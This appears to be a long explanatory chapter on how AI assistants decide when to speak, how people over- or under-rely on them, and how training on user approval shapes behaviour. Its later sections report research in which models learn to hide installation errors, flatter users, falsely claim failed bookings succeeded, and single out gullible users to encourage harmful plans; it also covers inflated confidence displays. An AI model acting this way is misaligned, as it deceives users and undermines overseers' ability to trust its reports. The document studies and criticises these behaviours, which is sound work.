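Acceptance is easy to record, but it doesn't measure how much a suggestion helps. Suppose a bug fix has an 8 per cent chance of being accepted, takes 10 seconds to read and would save five minutes if accepted. Showing it would save an average of 0.08 × 300 − 10 = 14 seconds, but a filter that requires at least a 10 per cent chance of acceptance would hide it. A programmer may also get a useful idea from a suggestion they reject.

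The problem gets worse if the assistant uses predicted acceptance to choose between suggestions. The first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution, so maximising acceptance favours offering code in small pieces. Suppose a programmer would accept a complete function 40 per cent of the time, saving a minute, and its first word 90 per cent of the time, saving one second. The system would choose the word, even though the function saves 24 seconds on average and the word saves 0.9, ignoring reading time.

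Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias using 164 programming problems with known solutions. They cut each correct solution off at every possible point and used a model trained on Copilot logs to predict which fragment a programmer would be most likely to accept. Given only the problem description, the model showed no clear bias toward short fragments. But when it was also given at least the first line of the solution, its top-ranked fragment ended within the first fifth of the remaining code in over 60 problems. In at least 40 problems, that fragment was a single token, which is a word or part of one. Some of this bias may come from the training data, since Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions. Training a language model on users' approval carries a similar risk of rewarding flattery.

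### A benchmark with a simulated phone user

Testing assistants on people is slow, so Nathani and colleagues built a simulated phone on which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant. The phone has nine main apps, including email, calendar and shopping. Each app is a finite state machine, a set of screens with fixed actions that lead from one to another. To send an email, the simulated user has to open the app, start a message and fill in each field. The assistant can read from every app directly.

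The user acts first in each turn. The assistant sees the action and any new notifications, looks up information if it needs to, and either waits or proposes a specific task. It can't change anything until the user accepts. In one scenario, an email arrives about the budget for the user's flat search. The assistant checks her saved listings, finds several that are too expensive and offers to remove them.

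The benchmark has 143 scenarios of up to ten turns, and Nathani and colleagues ran each one four times. A run succeeds if the user's goal has been met by the end, whether through her own actions or the assistant's.

| Assistant | Success rate | Success in all four runs | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
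| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 11.9% | 16.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores probably understate what assistants could do by late 2026, but comparing them is still informative. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded equally often, but Gemini needed about one and a half times as many proposals. The user accepted proposals from Qwen, which is small enough to run on a phone, almost as often as Gemini's, but Qwen often failed to carry them out.

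Some proposals came too early. The assistant might offer to act on an email when the user could see only its sender and subject, and the user would ignore the offer and read the email first. This happened with 18 per cent of Claude's proposals and 75 per cent of Gemma's. In most of these cases the simulation's ten turns ran out before the user decided, so a longer simulation might give different acceptance rates.

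### Choosing messages by how they change the user's plan

The phone assistants rely on the language model to work out what the user needs to hear. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, compared a language-model agent with one that reasons explicitly about a person's beliefs. Their method, Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment (GOMA), estimates what the person knows and wants, then predicts her plan with and without each fact the robot could tell her. The value of a message is:

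value = sum over her possible actions of (after × log(after / before)) − cost of speaking

"Before" and "after" are the probabilities that she takes an action without and with the message. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The robot also uses this measure to value questions, by calculating how much an answer would change its own plan, and it gives silence a value of zero.

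Suppose she needs a plate and is equally likely to look in four places, while the robot knows the plates are on the coffee table. Telling her raises the probability that she goes there from 0.25 to 1, so the sum is log 4, or about 1.39. If the penalty for speaking is 0.5, the robot should tell her. If she were already 90 per cent likely to go there, the sum would be only 0.11 and the robot should stay silent. A fact unrelated to her goal wouldn't change her plan.

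The formula rewards a change of plan even if the change barely helps. If she is equally likely to take either of two routes and one is one step shorter, telling her so scores log 2 − 0.5, or about 0.19, so the robot would interrupt her to save one step. Ying and colleagues use this measure because the effect of a message on the whole task is hard to predict.

The GOMA experiments used a simulated household where a person and an assistant collect objects for tasks such as setting a table. The language-model agent, CoELA, mostly reported progress on its own part of the work. When asked to help find a fork, it would later say that it had found one, but it didn't tell the person when it had seen other things they were looking for. Tasks took fewer steps with GOMA than with CoELA, both with a simulated partner and with 12 human participants. The participants also rated GOMA as better at understanding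 their goals. Both systems inferred those goals in the same way, but people could see from GOMA's messages that it had understood them.

GOMA uses language models to help infer goals, interpret what the person says and phrase its messages, so this experiment supports adding an explicit model of beliefs to a language model rather than replacing the language model. CoELA dates from 2023, and its poor messages may partly reflect how its designers set it up. Newer models can infer much more about users, but the BASIS results suggest that they still give better answers when they first have to work out the user's beliefs.

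### What simulated users leave out

The GOMA study also shows how a simulated user can mislead designers. One of its comparison assistants told the user about randomly chosen objects she didn't know about, whether or not she needed them. This worked slightly better than saying nothing to the simulated user, because an occasional message was useful, but no better with real people, who stopped paying attention after too many irrelevant messages.

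The phone benchmark has the same weakness. Its simulated user loses nothing when a proposal interrupts her, and Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation leaves out fatigue and differences in how much users trust the assistant. They treat a low proposal rate as better, but the benchmark doesn't specify how much success is worth giving up to avoid another interruption. It could give a high score to an assistant like Chen and colleagues' frequent version, which helped people pass tests but which most of them didn't prefer.

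Results also depend on which model plays the user. On 50 of the scenarios, the simulated user accepted 79.8 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals when played by GPT-5-mini, 49.5 per cent when played by Claude and 80.0 per cent when played by Qwen. Nathani and colleagues report that the assistants' ranking stayed the same, which is nearly true for acceptance rates but not for success rates. Gemini 3 Flash had the third-highest success rate when GPT-5-mini played the user, tied for first when Claude did, and was clearly first when Qwen did.

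Designers can use simulated users to test whether an assistant can notice a task and carry it out, but not yet to learn how often it should speak. That requires trials long enough for people to start ignoring the assistant.

### What deployed coding agents do

Several commercial coding agents now start work without a prompt. Cursor Automations, Anthropic's Claude Code Routines and Google's Jules can run on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a change to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Bui and Evangelopoulos, who work at Google, examined public documentation for five deployed agents, including these three. They found no description of an agent that estimates how disruptive it would be to interrupt a developer or considers staying silent. Cursor Automations has a memory that might let it learn from feedback, but the documentation doesn't make clear whether this affects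 what it shows.

The companies may use methods they haven't published. Interruption may also matter less when an agent leaves its work for the developer to review later, which gives her some of the benefit of bounded deferral. She can still end up with more than she has time to review, as clinicians did with their reminders.

Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest running an agent's decision-making silently during normal work and recording what it would have said, including messages it chose to withhold. People would then judge each decision using only the information available at the time. Acceptance logs can't provide this evidence because they don't record the useful things an agent never said.

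## Adjusting reports to users who trust the system too much or too little

An acceptance log also doesn't record whether the user should have accepted each suggestion. A programmer who accepts nine suggestions in ten may have an excellent assistant, or she may have stopped checking a poor one. To tell these cases apart, researchers measure over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance, the share of correct advice that they reject.

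### Measuring both errors

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was right about half the time. The researchers counted only cases where the advice disagreed with a participant's first answer, because someone who already agrees has no decision to make.

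People who saw ordinary advice failed to switch to it 34 per cent of the time when it was right (under-reliance) and switched to it 56 per cent of the time when it was wrong (over-reliance). Highlighting the words GPT-4o had been least certain of reduced over-reliance to 38 per cent. Under-reliance rose to 48 per cent, but that rise was not statistically significant. A sentence reminding people to verify the answer did better, with 44 per cent over-reliance and 29 per cent under-reliance. But the reminder brought no clear overall improvement in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, and people might learn to ignore it if they saw it every day.

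Bo and colleagues also divide the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. The reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62. The ratio can be misleading by itself. Someone who accepts 10 per cent of right advice and 2 per cent of wrong advice has a ratio of 5 but rejects 90 per cent of the right advice.

### How wording changes what people accept

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how an AI's messages affect both errors. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes pieces for an AI to place. Only the person can see the target pattern, and only the AI can see the 24 available pieces. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are several, the AI may pick the wrong one and report only that it has placed the pink piece.

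In the experiment, 210 people took the place of the person giving instructions. They read each conversation up to one of the AI's replies, then chose whether to accept the placement, undo it, ask about it or give a more specific instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Wrong placements accepted | Right placements not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78.3% | 21.0% |
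| Message with a precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 21.4% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the errors | 36.4% | 26.3% |
| Description, with hedges when the AI was unsure | 50.2% | 39.9% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 30.1% | 35.2% |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong placements as often as right ones. Describing the piece reduced over-reliance by 21 percentage points and left under-reliance almost unchanged, because people could compare the piece the AI had placed with the one they meant. The AI can describe the piece without knowing how likely it is to be wrong. Sources can also help by giving people something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers and increased appropriate reliance on right ones.

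The hedges in the third version worked well, but the researchers decided where to hedge using the correct answers, which a real assistant wouldn't have. All the hedged placements were wrong, and people still accepted 34 per cent of them.

In the fourth, more realistic version, the researchers asked the AI, GPT-4.1, for the probability that each piece was the intended one, and added a hedge when these probabilities were widely spread. On the turns in this experiment, GPT-4.1's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right placements from wrong ones. Of its 42 hedges, 29 (69 per cent) fell on errors, while about 64 per cent of all placements were wrong. When a right placement was hedged, acceptance was 49 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the description alone.

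Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges based on a model's own uncertainty can do more harm than good. The differences between descriptions with and without these hedges were not statistically significant, but the harm could be larger with a more accurate assistant. At the experiment's accuracy, people would make the right decision about 56 per cent of the time with descriptions alone and 54 per cent with the added hedges. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time and people's acceptance rates stayed the same, these figures would be 75 and 59 per cent, because far more of the hedges would be attached to correct placements.

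Newer models may not solve this problem. In separate tests, the uncertainty of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also predicted their errors only weakly. Adding pieces that resembled the target led the models to make many more mistakes but made them only slightly less certain. They often chose a lookalike with nearly as much confidence as they would have had in the right piece.

### Arguing for or against the advice

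The versions above treat every user alike, but the same message can be too persuasive for one person and not persuasive enough for another. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested assistants that adapt to the user's current trust. The assistant adds a supporting explanation (reasons for its answer) when trust is low and a counter-explanation (reasons the answer might be wrong) when trust is high.

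Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants made a decision, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the assistant to control its accuracy, which was 71 per cent, or 64 per cent in an overconfident version. Without help, the public was right 67 per cent of the time and the doctors 74 per cent.

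Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports the same pattern among dermatologists. Raising everyone's trust would therefore lead doctors to reject fewer correct diagnoses but accept more wrong ones.

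The assistant gave supporting explanations when trust was below 5 and counter-explanations when it was above 8. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 per cent, depending on the task and the assistant. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent. Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

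Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulated assistant with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the science questions. The model answered each question ten times with its reasoning, and the most common answer became its advice. A supporting explanation came from one of the answers that agreed with this advice. If any answers disagreed, a counter-explanation came from one of them, so the model never had to generate a separate objection. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1 to 44.4 per cent, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4 to 42.4 per cent.

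One weakness of these comparisons is that they cover only moments when trust was low or high, and the explanations may have changed which people and problems ended up in those groups. Participants also had to wait 15 seconds when they received a supporting explanation, so the wait may explain part of the benefit. The length of an explanation may matter too. *UC Irvine study finds mismatch between human perception and reliability* (Ashbach, 2025) describes research in which people had more confidence in longer explanations even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

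High trust can also be justified. Suppose a counter-explanation reduces the share of wrong advice that highly trusting users accept by 14 percentage points, as in the Llama test, but also reduces the share of right advice they accept by 5 points. If the two errors are equally harmful, the counter-explanation helps only when the assistant is right in fewer than about 74 per cent of its disagreements with users. The assistant should therefore compare a user's trust with its own accuracy on that kind of problem instead of using a fixed threshold.

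Estimating trust is another obstacle. The researchers tried five ways to infer it from what happened during the session, such as the assistant's recent accuracy. The best had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and none was good at detecting moments of high or low trust, so for now an assistant would have to keep asking users how much they trust it.

Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. Otherwise, a user who reads only reasons in favour of an answer may think she has read the whole case. The assistant could make explanations for and against the answer available, and use its estimate of her trust only to choose which to show first.

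### Making people stop and think

An assistant can also reduce over-reliance by making users think before they accept its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied designs that do this, called cognitive forcing, such as asking for the user's own answer first or making them wait for the advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its design by user ratings would probably have dropped the most effective ones.

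Friction, such as a pause, could annoy users less if the assistant used it only when their trust is high. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was above 8. When trust was low, they tried to reduce under-reliance by displaying "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, but this didn't help, and the message was false because the assistant was doing no extra reasoning.

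Over-reliance is probably higher in everyday use than in these experiments. Srinivasan and Thomason had everyone answer before seeing the advice, as did Bo and colleagues, and answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing.

### Saying 99 per cent to be believed at 90

The methods so far do not change the assistant's estimate. A designer could also adjust the number the user sees so that her misreading of it leads her to the right belief.

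Suppose an assistant is 90 per cent sure that a drone can finish its flight, which is odds of 9 to 1, and its confidence is accurate. The operator is cautious about such figures and halves their log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. When she hears 9 to 1, she believes 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. To make her believe 9 to 1, the assistant has to state the square of those odds, 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.988.

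Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a more general version of this adjustment:

stated log-odds = α × true log-odds + β

The log-odds here are for the answer the system recommends, so the adjustment never changes the recommendation. The drone example has α = 2 and β = 0. A positive β sets a minimum for the confidence the system reports. If β is 1, the system reports 73 per cent confidence even when its actual confidence is 50 per cent.

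The researchers collected thousands of responses from people who answered a two-option question, saw advice and could then revise their answer. They trained one neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict how much. They then chose the α and β that gave the best predicted final answers. These values made the advice look more confident than it was.

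New participants saw either the original or the inflated confidence while identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments or a person's income level. Their accuracy rose with inflated confidence on nearly all the tasks. British participants did only the painting and city tasks, where their accuracy rose by 8.5 and 1.7 percentage points respectively.

The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and it was much more accurate than most individuals. On paintings, for example, it was right about 90 per cent of the time, while people alone were right 64 per cent of the time. Almost anything that made participants follow it more would have helped. They knew roughly how accurate the advice was but got no feedback on their own answers, so they had no easy way to learn how much more accurate it was than they were. Including a group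 that was told this would have shown whether the false figures were necessary. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say that it isn't suitable for practical use.

### An instrument that exaggerates

*Assisted Perception*, by Reddy, Levine and Dragan, applies the same idea to what people see. The system estimates the true state of the world, predicts what the user will believe after each possible observation, and shows her the one that should bring her beliefs closest to that estimate. To learn her biases, it finds out after each attempt at a task what she was trying to do, then looks for the model of her perception that best explains her actions.

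In one test, 12 people played a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft without letting it tilt. The system learned that they acted as though the craft was tilting less than the indicator showed, so it exaggerated the tilt on the indicator by a different amount for each person. Participants then kept the craft significantly more level.

The same people did three other tasks. In a driving game with a delayed picture, the system replaced old images with a prediction of the current view, and people stayed on the road much better. In the other two tasks, the system only selected which true information to show, much as the drone-alert planner does. It helped people recognise handwritten digits by choosing which row of the image to reveal next, and helped them find their way around a map by choosing which nearby object to mention.

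The researchers didn't measure what people believed, so the exaggerated indicator may have helped because a larger tilt is easier to see. If so, magnifying the scale and labeling it would help just as much without giving a false reading. The paper mentions another honest solution, the warning on car mirrors that objects may be closer than they appear, which helps drivers interpret the image without changing it.

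### When the correction misfires

A distorted report gives an accurate impression only to a user who misreads it in the expected way. Suppose a second operator takes the stated 0.988 literally. She expects the drone to fail about once in 82 flights, but it actually fails once in ten. If she checks a drone only when the risk is above 5 per cent, she will skip a check she should have made. The same problem arises if the first operator reads the figure to a colleague or enters it in a log.

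People do differ in how they read confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, describe a person's reading with two numbers:

log-odds of belief = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

The person's general trust in the AI is b, and her sensitivity to its stated confidence is w. The operator who halves log-odds has b = 0 and w = 0.5. In the experiment with 200 people, the average starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, and w varied widely. If the system told someone with these average values that it was 90 per cent confident, she would believe about 89 per cent and need no correction. If it said 98.8 per cent, she would believe about 97 per cent.

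The correction also fails if the user learns of it. Once the first operator knows the rule, she can convert a reported 0.988 back to 0.9 and then discount it to 0.75 as before. To get her back to 0.9, the assistant would have to report odds of 6,561 to 1, a probability of 0.99985. She might reasonably ignore all its figures, and its honest reports would lose credibility too, as with white lies in explanations.

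She might not discover the distortion from experience alone. She believes 0.9 when the assistant says 0.988, and the drone succeeds nine times in ten, so her habit of halving seems to work. The distortion improves her belief about this drone but reinforces that habit, so she will still misread an honest figure from any other system.

Reddy and colleagues are more optimistic about adaptation. They say that performance tends to improve when users adjust to the system. This is plausible for a tilt indicator, where a player can see the result of each correction within seconds. It is less likely for a stated probability, because a single success or failure is little evidence of whether the figure was right.

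### Teaching people to read honest confidence

The alternative is to state the real probability and help users learn what it means. Li and Steyvers's experiment suggests that people can learn this sort of thing quickly. Participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. They did this 50 times in a session of about nine minutes.

One group had an AI that overstated its confidence. In the first ten trials, they judged 62 per cent of its wrong answers to be right, but in the last ten this fell to 19 per cent. Their overall accuracy rose from 55 to 87 per cent. In the standard group, where confidence above 50 per cent generally meant the answer was right, accuracy rose from 62 to 86 per cent. Overstating confidence therefore lowered people's accuracy at first and brought no clear advantage by the end. Another group, whose AI was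 less accurate when it was more confident, had much more trouble, and 44 per cent of them never learned to interpret the AI's confidence well.

The standard version's stated confidence wasn't fully accurate, however. Because of how the researchers generated it, the AI was almost always right when its stated confidence was 73 per cent. The large gap between its confidence in right and wrong answers also made learning easier than with most real systems. Participants had no useful knowledge of their own and got immediate feedback, which doctors and drone operators often don't get. A short training session on past cases with known outcomes could provide some of that feedback before the work begins.

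Someone who asks a chatbot a single question can't practise with it, so its choice of words matters more. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) reports that chatbots use "likely" to mean about 80 per cent, but people take it to mean about 65. This is close to the halving in the drone example, which would turn 80 per cent into 67. The chatbot can correct the misunderstanding by giving the number or by choosing a phrase that people understand as 80 per cent. Choosing such a phrase is honest because "likely" has no exact meaning apart from how people use it, whereas "98.8 per cent" is false if the system's estimate is 90. In the research that Ashbach describes, rewording answers to match the model's actual confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

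Training takes time, whereas a distorted display may produce better decisions on the first day. As in the drone experiment, though, better decisions wouldn't necessarily mean better understanding.

### Automation bias in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. A system that secretly inflated its confidence would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that overseers be able to interpret its output correctly.

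These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias but sets no limit on how much wrong advice people may accept. A provider might try to comply with a standing warning like the one Bo and colleagues tested, even if users still accepted much of the wrong advice. The article also doesn't mention under-reliance, so a provider that tested only for automation bias could fail to notice that a warning makes people reject correct advice.

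## Assistants trained on user approval: from flattery to manipulation

Companies can easily find out whether users like an assistant's answers, so they often use people's ratings as a reward in training. The assistant can then earn more reward either by improving the outcome or by improving the user's opinion of the outcome.

Suppose an assistant writes a report that is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 because it contains some errors. The user rates the report 0.6 if the assistant points out the errors and 0.9 if it doesn't. If the assistant initially mentions its errors half the time, its average rating is 0.75. Training makes responses with above-average ratings more common, so the assistant gradually learns not to mention its errors, even if nobody intended this.

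The user might find the errors herself and lower her rating to 0.2. Silence would still earn a higher rating on average unless, at least 43 per cent of the time, she found them before rating the report. People often rate an answer as soon as they have read it, so they find many errors too late to affect the rating.

### Rating work that the user can't fully see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a more general version of this result. They analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of an assistant's behaviour and training favours the kind they prefer. In their model, the person sees only part of what the assistant did and judges it by what she believes happened. On average:

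perceived value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If the behaviour that looks best to the user isn't truly the best, switching to it from the best behaviour raises the perceived value and lowers the true value. This is possible only if the user overestimates the assistant's work more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the assistant gains by making the user overestimate its work, and overjustification when the assistant does worse overall in order to stop the user underestimating it. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the user.

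In one example, an assistant that installs software can hide error messages from the log the user reads. If the log doesn't mention a program, the assistant may have skipped it, or it may have failed to install it and hidden the error. A user who rarely suspects hidden errors will prefer a log with no error to one that shows an error, so the assistant learns to hide them. Training on approval can also teach an assistant to say too much. Suppose a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging. The user would rather not read a long log, but if she tends to think a missing message means the assistant skipped the installation, the assistant learns to turn on detailed logging anyway.

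A good user model could help. Lang and colleagues tested a method that accounts for what a simulated person can't see. Standard RLHF produced the wrong behaviour in all four tests, while this method produced the right behaviour in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth test, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so no amount of feedback could show how much the person minded the suppression. The method also requires knowing what each person suspects when she sees nothing, which is hard to find out.

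### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

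The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter account published earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

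A modest change in weighting could have a large effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69, but at 40 per cent the flattering answer does, by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes results from training the model without the ratings, so it isn't clear how much they contributed.

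OpenAI didn't test specifically for sycophancy before the launch. The model did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. But the trial relied on measures of approval, such as ratings and usage, which can't reveal that a model has become too sycophantic. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users liked it.

The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials go well. It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help when users later regret taking the model's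 advice, but not when they never learn that the advice was bad.

### Singling out the users who can be swayed

OpenAI's update affected users in general, but an assistant may also learn to manipulate only the people who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the user.

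Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage users who said they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. It learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the user couldn't see the error. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions, and to leave out the dangers when users asked whether to try something harmful.

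In the conversations about temptation, the researchers then made most users reward good advice. The rest, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A developer watching average ratings could easily miss this. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 0.8, while the susceptible 2 per cent rate it 0.3 and would rate harmful encouragement 0.9. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.790, and giving the susceptible users harmful encouragement instead raises it to 0.802. The difference is tiny, but the model can still learn to treat these users differently because it learns from individual conversations.

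The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could have given developers false confidence. Even without the added examples, the harmful training often changed those scores little or not at all.

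Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. This is harder to detect because each remark could be reasonable advice.

The study can't show how common such behaviour would be with real users, because the researchers designed the simulated ones to reward it. They argue that a small minority of real people giving similar ratings would be enough to produce it. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems. The experiment also shows a danger in any assistant that models its users. The assistant can use what it infers about a person's judgement to decide what she needs to hear, but also to identify harmful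 behaviour that she is unlikely to penalise.

### What agreement does to people's judgement

Experiments show that a chatbot's agreement can affect how users see their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they also rated the chatbot's answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

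The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the agreeable chatbot made people's judgement worse or the disapproving one made them more apologetic. It also had no neutral chatbot, and the researchers note that people often took neutral answers as agreement.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without a chatbot, and their results are more reassuring. They had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported that leaning. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the chatbot. A more sycophantic version reduced this effect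 but didn't push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3 per cent had wrongly expected the ordinary chatbot to push people's views further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result by arguing that one-sided advice still contains useful information, and that people who expect a chatbot to agree with them can allow for its bias. In keeping with this, the chatbot made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Those who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leanings.

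A chatbot may have less to teach users about their own quarrels than about investing, because most of what it knows about those quarrels comes from the users themselves. The investment results are therefore weak evidence that sycophancy is harmless in personal advice.

Longer use may also have effects that a single decision can't show. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those in the chatbot groups discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot. People with the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. The difference is small and satisfaction was an exploratory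 measure, so the result needs confirmation.

The studies also differ on how much sycophancy users want. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked to all three kinds of chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But their ordinary chatbot was already fairly agreeable, so people may like agreement only up to a point. If so, training on approval would still produce sycophancy, but companies would have little to gain from making it extreme.

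### Whether newer models flatter less

Some newer models are less sycophantic, but progress has been uneven. Anthropic reports that, after training aimed at this problem, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and that it also improved on other subjects. According to company figures quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

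Sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose and then fell. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, with no significant difference between the first and last. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user repeats requests, pushes back or appeals to personal experience. The models tended to give in to the user or, when told to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive. The test is probably harder than ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that another model had already failed.

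### Where adapting to a user becomes manipulation

An assistant can take a user's feelings into account without being sycophantic. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a team lead who is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects that it was deliberate. The assistant can acknowledge her frustration and help her draft a complaint, but it shouldn't agree that the delay was deliberate unless she has evidence. They score responding to feelings separately from agreeing with unsupported claims, so a model doesn't lose points for being kind.

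One way to separate adaptation from manipulation is to let the assistant adapt its tone, timing and level of detail to the user, but not tell her anything false. This would rule out the lie about the booking, but an assistant can also mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them.

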